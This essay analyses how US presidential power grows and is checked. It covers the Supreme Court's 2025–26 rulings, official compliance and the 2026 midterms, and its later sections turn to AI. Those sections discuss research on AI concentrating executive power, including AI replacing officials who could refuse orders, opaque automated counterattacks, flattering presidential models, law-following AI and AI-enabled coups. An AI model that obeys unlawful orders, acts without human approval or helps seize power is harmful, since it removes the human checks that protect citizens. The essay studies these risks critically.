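Accretion in the American presidency only partly overlaps with erosion. Congress can give a president power over trade without making elections less fair. American institutions can also judge a pattern of conduct when their members choose to. The second article of impeachment that the House Judiciary Committee approved against Nixon covered his misuse of several agencies over several years. Voters can weigh a whole record too. But removing a president is hard, and voters have many other things to weigh.

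### The Supreme Court's 2025–26 term

The president had openly announced or defended every act in the term's main disputes about his power, so how visible the acts were can't explain why he won some disputes and lost others. He lost on tariffs, on birthright citizenship and, for now, on dismissing Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. He won on dismissing the heads of other agencies and on immigration.

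The citizenship case, *Trump v. Barbara*, had nearly every feature that makes overreach easy for the checks to catch. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order denying citizenship to babies born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the country and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof", and in 1898 the Court had applied it to a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents. The order was not due to take effect for 30 days, which gave opponents time to sue. Within three days a judge appointed by Ronald Reagan called it "blatantly unconstitutional", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'*. Spanish Journal's *Supreme Court Rules to Protect Birthright Citizenship in Landmark Case* reports that the order never took effect.

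On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck the order down by six votes to three. In comments collected by Harvard Law School (2026), the law professor Kenneth Mack writes that many observers had expected a vote of perhaps 7–2. Although the constitutional limit was clear, only five justices, a bare majority, relied on it. The sixth, Brett Kavanaugh, found that the order broke a federal statute (CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order*), and he thought Congress could write new exceptions. Trump immediately asked Congress to do so.

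The dispute over the citizenship order also gave presidents a lasting gain. In June 2025, before considering whether the order was lawful, the Court ruled on challenges to it in *Trump v. CASA* and held that district judges may not block a policy nationwide. *Looking back at 2025* (Chemerinsky, 2026) calls this a major victory for Trump and for future presidents. Within two weeks, the order's opponents got around the ruling through a class action, in which a New Hampshire judge protected a whole class of babies. But not every group of victims can bring a class action so easily, so although the attempt to redefine citizenship failed, it left courts less able to stop future orders.

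In immigration, Congress had given the executive much more room. Temporary protected status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. The law that created it allows "no judicial review" of a decision to end it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Roberts led a fractured Supreme Court to wins for the right* (2026). The Court let the administration end it for about 350,000 Haitians and 6,000 Syrians. In another case, the Court held that people whom border agents stop on the Mexican side have not arrived in the United States, so they have no right to apply for asylum. It also gave border officers more latitude over green-card holders accused of crimes, according to AP's *Takeaways from Supreme Court term* (2026).

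| Act | Who could sue | Legal line | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency tariffs | Importers and states | Tax power belongs to Congress; emergency statute does not mention tariffs | Lost, after about a year of payments |
| Citizenship order | Families and states | Fourteenth Amendment and an 1898 precedent | Lost before it took effect |
| Dismissal of Lisa Cook | Cook | Statute requires cause | Lost for the time being |
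| Dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter | Slaughter | Statute requires cause; 1935 precedent on the same agency | Won |
| End of protected status for Haitians and Syrians | People who held it | Statute limits judicial review | Won |
| Turning back asylum seekers | Asylum seekers and an aid group | Disputed meaning of "arrives in" | Won |

Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission was public, she could sue, and it violated the text of a statute that the Court had unanimously upheld for the same agency. On those features alone she had a stronger claim than the importers, but she lost because six justices thought the old precedent was wrong. Even a clear legal rule therefore restrains a president only while judges are willing to uphold it.

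The protected-status case suggests that the checks are also weak at catching improper motives. The challengers argued that racial hostility lay behind the decision about Haitians, and Justice Elena Kagan's dissent listed Trump's remarks about them, but the majority was not persuaded. Leah Litman, a law professor at the University of Michigan, contrasts this with 2019, when Chief Justice Roberts rejected a "contrived" reason for adding a citizenship question to the census (ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump’s power but was unwilling to go as far*). In Trump's second term, she says, the Court has sometimes ruled against the administration but has been unwilling to call its stated reasons false. If she is right, the Court is less likely to stop a president who uses a lawful power for a bad purpose than one who claims a power he doesn't have.

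### How analysts add up the term

Sarah Isgur, a legal commentator, says the Court has made presidents answer for more of what the executive branch does while weakening them in relation to Congress (ABC News' *Despite losses for Trump, Supreme Court enhanced presidential power* (2026)). Her account fits the tariff and removal cases well but the spending cases badly. Litman points to emergency rulings that let Trump withhold $4 billion in foreign aid and cancel about $800 million in health research grants. The Court decided both cases on technical grounds, but they involved control of money, which is Congress's strongest power.

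Lawyers disagree about how much credit the Court deserves for ruling against Trump. The litigator Elizabeth Price Foley thinks the rulings undercut the idea that the justices are politicians in robes. Pratik Shah, who often argues before the Court, replies that Trump's positions on citizenship and the Federal Reserve were too extreme to succeed, so their rejection is weak evidence of how the Court will rule in the next case (Hindustan Times' *How Supreme Court Navigated Momentous Term With Trump* (2026)). Shah's view supports the claim that the checks catch flagrant overreach, but it also implies that catching it is less of an achievement.

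Huq, who co-wrote the work on erosion, attributes the pattern to the justices' own commitments. He told the ABA Journal that they agree with Trump when he extends a long-standing Republican project and resist him when he departs from it. Tariffs offend free-market conservatives, but they have wanted presidential control of agencies for decades. Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the justices are reading the law as written. The two explanations predict most of the same votes, so one term's votes can't show which is right. They would predict different votes if a future president's overreach suited the majority's politics but broke the plain words of a statute.

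Harvard's Richard Re argues that the Court is very conservative and has also substantially checked the administration, and that partisans on each side tend to see only one of these facts. His colleague Laurence Tribe calls the Court's term a "train wreck". Chemerinsky and Sample stress in *SCOTUS Plate Tectonics* (2026) that at least three justices supported the president even when he lost. The Spectator Australia's *The Supreme Court is not in Trump's thrall* (2026) calls the result a draw. Re's description is the best of these because both of its claims about the Court are easy to document. The narrow votes matter more for predicting future rulings than for judging past ones, because a single appointment could lead the Court to reverse a 5–4 decision.

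### What 25 wins out of 31 measures

In another count, Erwin Chemerinsky, the law dean at Berkeley, found that the Court had favoured Trump in 25 of the 31 cases (81%) challenging his actions in his second term, according to a column by Jackie Calmes in the Los Angeles Times (2026).

That figure covers more than the 2025–26 term, and most of the cases appear to be emergency rulings, in which the justices decide whether a policy can operate while a lawsuit continues. In January 2026 Chemerinsky counted 20 wins and four losses in such rulings during 2025, plus the win in *CASA*. Adding tariffs, Cook and citizenship would make seven losses, but 25 wins out of 31 leaves only six. He must have left out or reclassified at least one case, and Calmes does not explain which.

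Other counts differ for similar reasons. The ABA Journal gives the administration 21 wins and six losses in emergency cases and two wins and three losses in regular ones, a 72% win rate overall. But it lists the December 2025 ruling against sending the National Guard to Chicago as a regular case, though it was an emergency order. All these totals also weight every case equally, so a win that let the administration cancel $65 million in teacher-training grants counts as much as the loss of tariffs that had raised more than $130 billion.

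A bigger problem is that the administration chose which losses to take to the Supreme Court. It had asked the Court to intervene against only about a fifth of the rulings it lost, according to Fox News, and the law professor Jonathan Adler thinks the solicitor general picked cases in which lower-court judges had been too aggressive. If the administration lost 150 times in lower courts, took 30 of those cases to the Supreme Court and won 24, its success rate there would be 80%, but 126 of the 150 rulings against it would still stand.

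Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* reports that, in the first year of the term, the justices granted at least part of what the applicant wanted in 24 of 27 orders involving the administration's policies, but disturbed the lower court's ruling in three of 28 unrelated orders. Sympathy for the administration and better choice of cases could each account for some of that gap.

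Chemerinsky's figure therefore measures how often the justices sided with the administration in disputes it had largely chosen. It is good evidence that the Supreme Court was friendlier to Trump than the lower courts were, but not that 81% of his overreach succeeded.

### Whether officials obey

Trump ended the emergency tariffs on the day he lost the case. The administration has complied much less reliably in less prominent cases. A Washington Post analysis in July 2025 found accusations of defiance or evasion in about a third of more than 160 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 orders that immigration authorities had violated in 74 cases since the start of that month. Many involved a single detainee whose hearing or release came late or not at all.

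Disobedience can also build up gradually. Openly defying the Supreme Court over tariffs would have caused a crisis, but each missed deadline in a detention case affects one person and rarely makes the news. Judges can hold officials in contempt, but that takes time, and higher courts do not always back the judges. Fortune (2025) reported that the Supreme Court had undercut judges who said the administration had violated their orders.

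Government lawyers have also argued repeatedly that courts can't review the president's decisions, or must defer to them almost completely. Jacob Sullum of Reason shows them doing this in disputes over tariffs, the Alien Enemies Act, National Guard deployments and retaliation against opponents. They have lost several of these arguments. A president would gain more from winning on this point than on any single policy, because the win would protect later acts as well.

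### What the 2026 elections add

After their midterm victory, Democrats will chair the committees of both houses from January 2027 and be able to issue subpoenas (Hindustan Times, *Arizona Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari threatens Trump with subpoenas as Democrats sweep midterms*, 2026). People with a strong motive to investigate the president will then have a way to expose hidden conduct. The incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee has promised to examine the Trump family's cryptocurrency deals and other businesses (Gioino, *‘Lawyer up’*, 2026).

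Presidential profit is one kind of overreach that courts have missed. During Trump's first term, several groups sued him over foreign governments' payments to his hotels. After years of argument about who was entitled to sue, the Supreme Court ended the cases as moot in January 2021 without deciding whether he had violated the Constitution. A congressional committee can investigate such payments without proving, as a plaintiff must, that anyone was injured.

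Congressional investigations need witnesses to turn up. The House subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Committees usually rely on the Justice Department to prosecute people who ignore a subpoena, and the president controls that department. A Senate majority can reject his nominees, which is a firmer check. In *A Third Impeachment?*, Singh (2026) also expects battles over tariffs and Iran. The House could impeach Trump again, but the Senate could not remove him without Republican votes. The elections will probably do much more to expose overreach than to stop it.

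### Slow gains that Congress and the courts undid

Three episodes suggest that presidents sometimes lose power they gained gradually, and so that checks do not always miss accretion. The first episode is weaker evidence than it looks.

After the Civil War, Congress regained the leading role that Lincoln had taken. The army shrank from about a million men in 1865 to fewer than 60,000 two years later. In 1866 the Supreme Court ruled that military commissions could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. Congress overrode 15 of Andrew Johnson's vetoes, and in 1868 the Senate came within one vote of removing him. But Lincoln's gains were rapid, public and tied to a war that ended, so this is a poor test of whether checks catch quiet growth in presidential power. Republicans also had huge majorities partly because most of the defeated southern states had no seats in Congress, which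 is unlikely to happen again.

Civil service reform is a much better counterexample. From Andrew Jackson's time, presidents gave federal jobs to party supporters. Each appointment was lawful, and together they made a large number of people dependent on the president and his party. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker, Charles Guiteau, shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 required competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs and let presidents extend the requirement to others.

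Public anger and self-interest both helped. Republicans had just lost the House and feared losing the presidency in 1884, so they had reason to protect their own appointees from a Democratic successor. Later presidents who were preparing to leave office extended the rules for the same reason, and by 1909 the system covered more than half of federal jobs. A governing party that expects to lose power can thus become willing to limit it. The reform took more than fifty years, and Trump's 2026 regulation has begun to move jobs back outside its protection.

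The third case is *Chevron* deference, a rule from a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It helped presidents of both parties change policy through regulation, without new laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the rule by six votes to three, in cases brought by herring-fishing companies that objected to paying for the observers the government put on their boats. That small, specific cost gave the companies the right to sue, which let them challenge the rule itself. Conservative lawyers had spent years preparing the argument, and three recent appointments to the Court had supplied the votes.

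Here the checks did catch the gradual accretion of executive power, but Congress gained only indirectly, because the power to settle what an unclear law means went to judges. Axios' *The Supreme Court hands Trump — and itself — more power* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the later removal case, in which the justices kept the agency's powers but discarded the independence that Congress had attached to them.

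### Flagrant acts that stood

Truman took the country to war in Korea openly and without authorization from Congress. Within days, Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, told the Senate that the president had no legal authority to do so, but that he would vote for the intervention if asked. Most of his colleagues also supported the war, so nobody with the power to stop Truman wanted to, and the courts were unlikely to hear a challenge.

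The internment of Japanese Americans is a harder case for anyone who trusts the courts. The government acted openly, the victims were easy to identify, and one of them, Fred Korematsu, took his case to the Supreme Court, which ruled against him six to three in December 1944. Most justices accepted the military's claim of necessity, and the victims had few powerful allies. On the same day, the Court ruled in another case that the government could not keep holding a citizen it accepted was loyal, but by then the camps had been open for more than two years.

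More recent examples were plain to see and didn't involve a popular war or a frightened public. Trump dismissed inspectors general without the required notice, but the judge thought reinstating them would be pointless. He also ignored the vote of both houses to end the war with Iran, and Congress lacked the votes for a binding resolution.

### How far the claim survives

The claim holds up best in court. A president who openly claims a new power, harms people who can afford lawyers and contradicts a text that the justices still respect will probably lose, though perhaps only after a year. The cases on tariffs, citizenship and Truman's steel seizure all fit this pattern. The claim fails for most decisions about war, because no judge will rule on them, and it failed for Slaughter, because the justices had changed their minds about the law.

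The other half of the claim is too strong, because checks can undo gradual gains in power. But this took decades in both the civil service and *Chevron* cases. The first depended on a party that feared defeat and the second on a change of judges. Both also had an event or a lawsuit that turned a diffuse grievance into a specific one. Without something similar, a gradual gain may last indefinitely, even if most people would say they oppose it if asked.

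The line between the two kinds of overreach is also less clear than the claim assumes. The tariffs were a flagrant use of a power that Congress had delegated in 1977 and that presidents had widened since. The Court removed the tariffs and left the rest of that power in place. Three reversals of slow gains can't show how common such reversals are, because historians have no list of the gains that nobody tried to reverse.

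## Slow accretion of presidential power through AI

A president depends on other people to use the office's formal powers, and some of them may delay, object or call a reporter. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could end much of that dependence. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division. He first made the argument in an October 2025 lecture, which presents AI as the next stage in the growth of presidential power that Schlesinger described.

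Rozenshtein sets out five mechanisms by which AI could increase presidential power. Four would extend what a president can do, and the fifth would tighten the president's control over the officials who carry it out. He thinks AI that exists now or will exist within a few years is good enough for all five. He also thinks current constitutional doctrine would allow them, so a president could gradually accumulate this power without clearly breaking any law.

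### Emergency powers

Rozenshtein thinks emergency powers have been limited mainly because emergencies end. AI could make emergencies almost continuous by helping foreign attackers find weaknesses in power grids, banks and water systems faster than defenders can fix them. In his example, a president answers one such attack by using AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. The doctrine of judicial deference permits this, and he traces it from the Supreme Court's approval of Lincoln's blockade of southern ports to its approval of Trump's travel ban in 2018.

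His claim that emergencies were "rare and time limited" is shaky, because in the same part of the lecture he counts more than 40 still in force. Both statements can be true if the first is about crises and the second about legal declarations. For example, Iran released its American hostages in January 1981, but the emergency President Carter declared over them is still in force. On that reading, though, the end of a crisis often didn't end the president's legal power, so AI would be removing a limit that was already weak. Most existing emergencies support foreign sanctions, so AI could still matter by giving presidents more reasons to use emergency powers at home.

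Rozenshtein also cited Trump's emergency tariffs as a current use of these powers and said that courts usually defer. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs.

There is little evidence that presidential power has begun to grow in this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* urges the president to use national emergency powers to build secure AI data centres faster. This is only a proposal, and its purpose is to speed up AI development, not to respond to an attack.

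### Near-complete enforcement

Federal law contains far more rules than officials can enforce, so prosecutors and agencies have to choose which violations to pursue. Courts have accepted this. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a violation alone, partly because agencies have limited resources. If software could detect every violation, that reason for leniency would disappear. A president could then argue that his duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" allows or even requires him to enforce everything.

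Rozenshtein points out that this would make the law harsher without a vote in Congress, which set penalties assuming that officials would overlook most minor offences. Suppose an offence carries a $1,000 fine and officials catch one offender in a hundred. Offenders then pay $10 on average. If officials catch everyone, the average rises to $1,000 under the same statute.

His evidence is mostly about detection. Clearview AI, a company that supplies facial recognition to federal and state police, has more than 60 billion images. The securities industry's own regulator uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. But in his main example, an order to find everyone who has overstayed a visa, immigration officers would still have to make the arrests, and the government would need many more detention places and judges. Ten million checks would also produce about 10,000 errors, even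 at 99.9% accuracy, his figure for the best facial recognition.

A president would probably prefer not to enforce every rule, because that would hurt his own supporters. He would gain more from a list of everyone who has broken some rule, so that his officials could choose whom to pursue. Such a list would give officials more discretion, whereas Rozenshtein mostly worries that their discretion will disappear. It would also make Gorsuch's fear of several agencies turning on one company much more realistic.

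### Dominance of public information

The First Amendment stops the government from censoring other people, but under the government speech doctrine it doesn't limit the government's own messages. Until now, the cost of writing and distributing those messages has limited their number. AI could produce millions of them at almost no cost and tailor each to its reader. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio who worries about safety reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. In this scenario, the White House also persuades social media companies to show fewer posts about the hearings.

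The evidence that this has begun comes from China. Leaked documents describe a system, built by the company GoLaxy, that monitors millions of posts a day and generates personalised replies. Rozenshtein says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. He gives no example of an American president doing anything similar.

American law is also less permissive than he suggests. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, though they may try to persuade them. Congress has long barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised.

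### Opaque national-security systems

Congress and the courts need time and an explanation to review a military decision, and AI may deprive them of both. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI system, whose designers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular result. The outer box is government secrecy. Courts already decline to decide many military disputes because they consider them political questions, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence in court.

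In his example, a foreign system probes the controls of the American electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. Within about a second, an American system selects a counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance. Three minutes after the probe, the American system has disrupted the attacker's air defences and power grids, but the president does not hear about it until breakfast.

Some of the necessary technology exists. Rozenshtein reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. An AI-controlled F-16 has fought human pilots in mock dogfights. However, Rozenshtein cites no case of a system beginning a counterattack without human approval.

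Official secrecy about AI is easier to document. According to The Blaze, a June 2026 executive order set up a classified process, run by the Treasury and the National Security Agency, to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A lawyer quoted in *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI Lawyer Says* (2026) wondered how much companies would learn about why their models were or weren't covered.

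The 3:47 a.m. example doesn't fit Rozenshtein's thesis very well, because the president in it loses power too. The executive branch gains power at the expense of Congress, but the president has no part in what might be an act of war.

### A model of the president's preferences

The fifth mechanism is the boldest. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein estimates that even a very engaged one has time for only 20 or 30 major issues. He imagines a model, "TrumpGPT", trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check their memos and decisions against it. The White House would periodically show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct any he disliked.

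Rozenshtein argues that this would fulfil the Supreme Court's reasoning in the removal cases, where the Court stressed that the whole nation elects the president. The Fourth Amendment would be little obstacle to monitoring staff, because federal employees have limited privacy in their work messages.

He sees a first attempt in early 2025, when Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), asked federal employees to describe their week's work. In the lecture he says DOGE used AI to assess whether that work was essential. He was more cautious that December, when he told Jack Goldsmith that he did not know how far the team had got and that DOGE was largely "a sort of shambles".

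In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the transcript of that conversation, Goldsmith doubted that anyone could train a model to reflect a president's wishes reliably. His example was a September 2025 attack in which American forces struck a suspected drug boat twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith also thought that a sensible president would want his experts to deliberate and would delegate some decisions to them.

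Rozenshtein replied that the model has to be better than the present arrangement, not perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that an instruction passes through six layers of officials and each passes on 90% of what it received. Only about 53% of what the president wanted would reach the bottom. A model that was right 70% of the time would do better if officials at the bottom consulted it directly, but worse than a close aide who is right 90% of the time. This fits Rozenshtein's view that such a model would be least useful for prominent decisions and most useful deep in the bureaucracy.

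Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein suggested starting with a narrower task, such as scoring every asylum application. That is the most plausible early use, because a president could change thousands of outcomes by adjusting one setting.

By the end, Rozenshtein was content to call AI the next advance in information technology, and he said that even a 10% stronger executive would matter a great deal. This position is much easier to defend than the lecture's claim of a "structural transformation", and it makes AI part of a long trend that includes the telegraph and television.

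### Whether the limits were practical

All this depends on Rozenshtein's premise that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". If he is wrong, AI could remove the practical limits and still leave much of the protection against presidential overreach in place.

It is wrong as a general claim. Truman had no practical difficulty seizing the steel mills, and he gave them back because he lost in court. Customs officers had no trouble collecting Trump's emergency tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled against them. Rozenshtein himself ends his lecture by praising legal constraints, including the surveillance reforms of the 1970s and the work of the lawyers who got the Supreme Court to limit detention after 2001.

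The premise applies much better to control inside the executive branch, which is what he was discussing when he stated it. Presidents have often had the authority to give an order and still failed to get the result they wanted. In 1952 Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

Legal limits on the president also depend on practical ones. In 2004 President Bush suspended part of a surveillance programme because senior officials who thought it unlawful prepared to resign. If software had done most of their work, their legal objection would have been equally sound, but their threat to resign would have worried him less. AI could therefore weaken a legal limit without anyone changing the law. *Slaughter* reduced Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so limits on the president now depend more on the practical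 difficulty of controlling those officials.

### DiNapoli's presidential model

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer studying at Harvard, agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office. Separate AI agents might cover defence, diplomacy and finance, or tasks such as legal analysis and criticism of the president's plans. The president would question them all through a single interface.

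Few rules would limit a president's own use of an AI model, because most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind him. He would still have to respect the Fourth Amendment when collecting data about Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require him to keep the model's prompts and answers. Congress could also refuse to fund a model that didn't keep these records. DiNapoli raises the harder question of whether a president who simply followed the model's advice would be giving away a duty the Constitution assigns to him personally.

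His case that such a model is inevitable is weaker. It relies partly on evidence that company executives increasingly use AI, including a survey by the software company SAP in which 44% said they would override a planned decision because of AI advice. SAP sells AI products, and a president has different incentives from a chief executive. But the model is more feasible than Rozenshtein's, because a small team could build it without changing how the agencies work. It would also increase the president's information advantage over Congress, one of the oldest sources of presidential power. DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters its user could create a dangerous echo chamber. A president might then become more confident without being better informed.

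### Fewer people who can refuse

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) propose a research agenda on these worries. They hypothesise that AI will favour the executive unless policy prevents it. Data centres and models are easier to control centrally than the skills of millions of workers, and the executive acts with more unity than Congress and has many more tasks to automate. They concede that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

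The risks they describe would weaken several of the checks that reversed past abuses. Reporters and members of Congress learned about Abu Ghraib and the Pentagon Papers from leaks, but the government would design its AI systems to keep secrets. If an automated system hacked a rival politician, investigators might struggle to prove that the government was responsible. Courts might not have time to stop an action that takes minutes. And an AI system would have none of the reasons a human official has to refuse an order, such as conscience or fear of prosecution under the next president.

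O'Keefe and colleagues then ask researchers to study whether citizens should be able to sue for damages when government AI violates their rights, and whether Congress could require its own approval for each use of such a system. They also ask when slowness and disagreement among officials protect liberty and when they only waste time. These are mostly open questions, so the agenda is more useful as a list of weak points than as evidence of how much power will shift to the president.

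### Law-following AI

The most developed remedy is to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, O'Keefe and colleagues think a future agent could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier writers had imagined programmers turning a few laws into computer code.

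They illustrate the need for this with a prison warden who forges a note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, who goes blind as a result. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under the civil rights statute, the staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. They would therefore bar AI agents from such jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. They are sceptical of a complete ban on government AI because it would also prevent improvements to public services.

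However, existing law may not suit AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it at enormous speed and scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software.

If government AI agents are to obey the law, someone must also decide what the law is. If an agent treats opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as authoritative, the president's own lawyers could authorise almost anything they are willing to defend in writing. An agent that follows only statutes and court rulings would be a stronger check. But if Congress passed a bill requiring such agents, the president could veto it, and he would probably argue that Congress cannot impose them on him.

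Law-following AI is a much better safeguard against flagrant abuse than against slow accretion of power, because even a perfect version would mainly catch open lawbreaking. It would refuse to forge a doctor's note, for example, but it would approve the hundredth lawful renewal of an emergency declaration.

### Federal practice up to late 2026

Federal use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that reported uses of generative AI at selected agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to speed up adoption, and the Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts that July. The department later gave its staff access to AI tools through a platform called GenAI.mil. These figures don't show whether the president's control over officials has increased.

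In early 2026 the Pentagon sought contract terms that would let it use models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

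The Pentagon's position has some democratic appeal, since voters did not choose Anthropic to set limits on the military. But "any lawful purpose" offers little protection where the law is permissive or the executive interprets it alone. A supplier is also a weak check if the government can buy from a competitor. Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab* mentions reports that the administration has used Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in cyber operations against other countries. If those reports are right, the break was incomplete. The essay mainly warns that a president with exclusive access to the best model could more easily abuse it unnoticed, for example by searching public data for damaging information about his opponents.

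On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how the companies should police themselves. It does not rest on a statute, and nobody can enforce it in court. The same day Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many documents. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the order also requires work on a proposed federal definition of the new term. The definition could matter more than the name if later rules depend on it.

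Five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He announced it in a social media post without saying what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). It will also consider how to respond to AI incidents under existing authorities.

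The task force appears to coordinate powers that its members already hold. They include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Trump can now dismiss at will, and the official who manages the federal workforce (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). A president can bring such people together under his chief of staff without a new law. Accretion of power often looks like this at the start, but so do many harmless task forces.

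### Gradual disempowerment

Other researchers expect people in general, presidents included, to lose power gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI did most of this work, a government would lose much of its reason to educate people or listen to them. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore taxpayers.

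The change might look like progress for a long time, with less crime and faster public services. People would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones. Eventually, both politicians and citizens could lose control over decisions. The example of the president who learns of a counterattack at breakfast fits this account better than it fits Rozenshtein's.

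Both accounts start with AI systems replacing people who could have refused orders, so the early evidence would look much the same. They differ over whether anyone remains in control. If a president can still inspect and reverse what the systems do, he has gained power, and voters can replace him. If he can't, electing a new president wouldn't restore control.

This outcome is much further off. The federal government still gets more than four fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In Rozenshtein's forecast, a president can gain some power with much less progress, which makes the forecast easier to believe over the next few years.

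### AI for Congress, courts and auditors

Congress, the courts and auditors can use AI too. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI could help members of Congress draft precise laws quickly and help citizens bring lawsuits. Agencies' AI systems could send updates to congressional committees or comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. Judges would have less reason to defer to the executive if AI gave them expertise comparable to an agency's. Rozenshtein also proposes reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

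Auditors might benefit most from AI. If GAO has time to read 1,000 of 100,000 cancelled grants, it has a 1% chance of seeing any particular one. Software could search them all for signs of retaliation. Automated systems can also keep exact records of what officials asked for, and the Watergate tapes showed how much such records can matter.

But these tools need access to records that the executive controls, and somebody has to be willing to act on what the tools find. In 2025 GAO did not sue even though it had evidence that the administration was withholding money. AI could help a senator write a better resolution to end a war, but it would not give her the votes to override a veto.

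## Sudden seizure with AI, and how it compares with accretion

In Rozenshtein's forecast, a president gains power gradually and mostly within the law. A president, a general or the head of a company might instead use AI to take control of a government suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

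### Replacing the people who can refuse

Seizing a state has always taken many people. Soldiers must occupy buildings, officials must carry out the new ruler's orders, and most other people must keep working. *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly argues that advanced AI could do these jobs, so a plotter would no longer need to win people over. Forethought's examples of refusals that have restrained leaders include soldiers who would not join coups and the Justice Department resignations of 1973.

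President Yoon's attempt in South Korea shows how much can depend on whether soldiers obey. He declared martial law late one evening in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, where staff blocked the doors with furniture. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Machines that followed Yoon's orders might have emptied the building before the vote.

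Three risk factors could make such machines available to a plotter. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The manufacturers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. A leader's ordinary wish for obedient staff can create this risk even if nobody is planning a coup yet.

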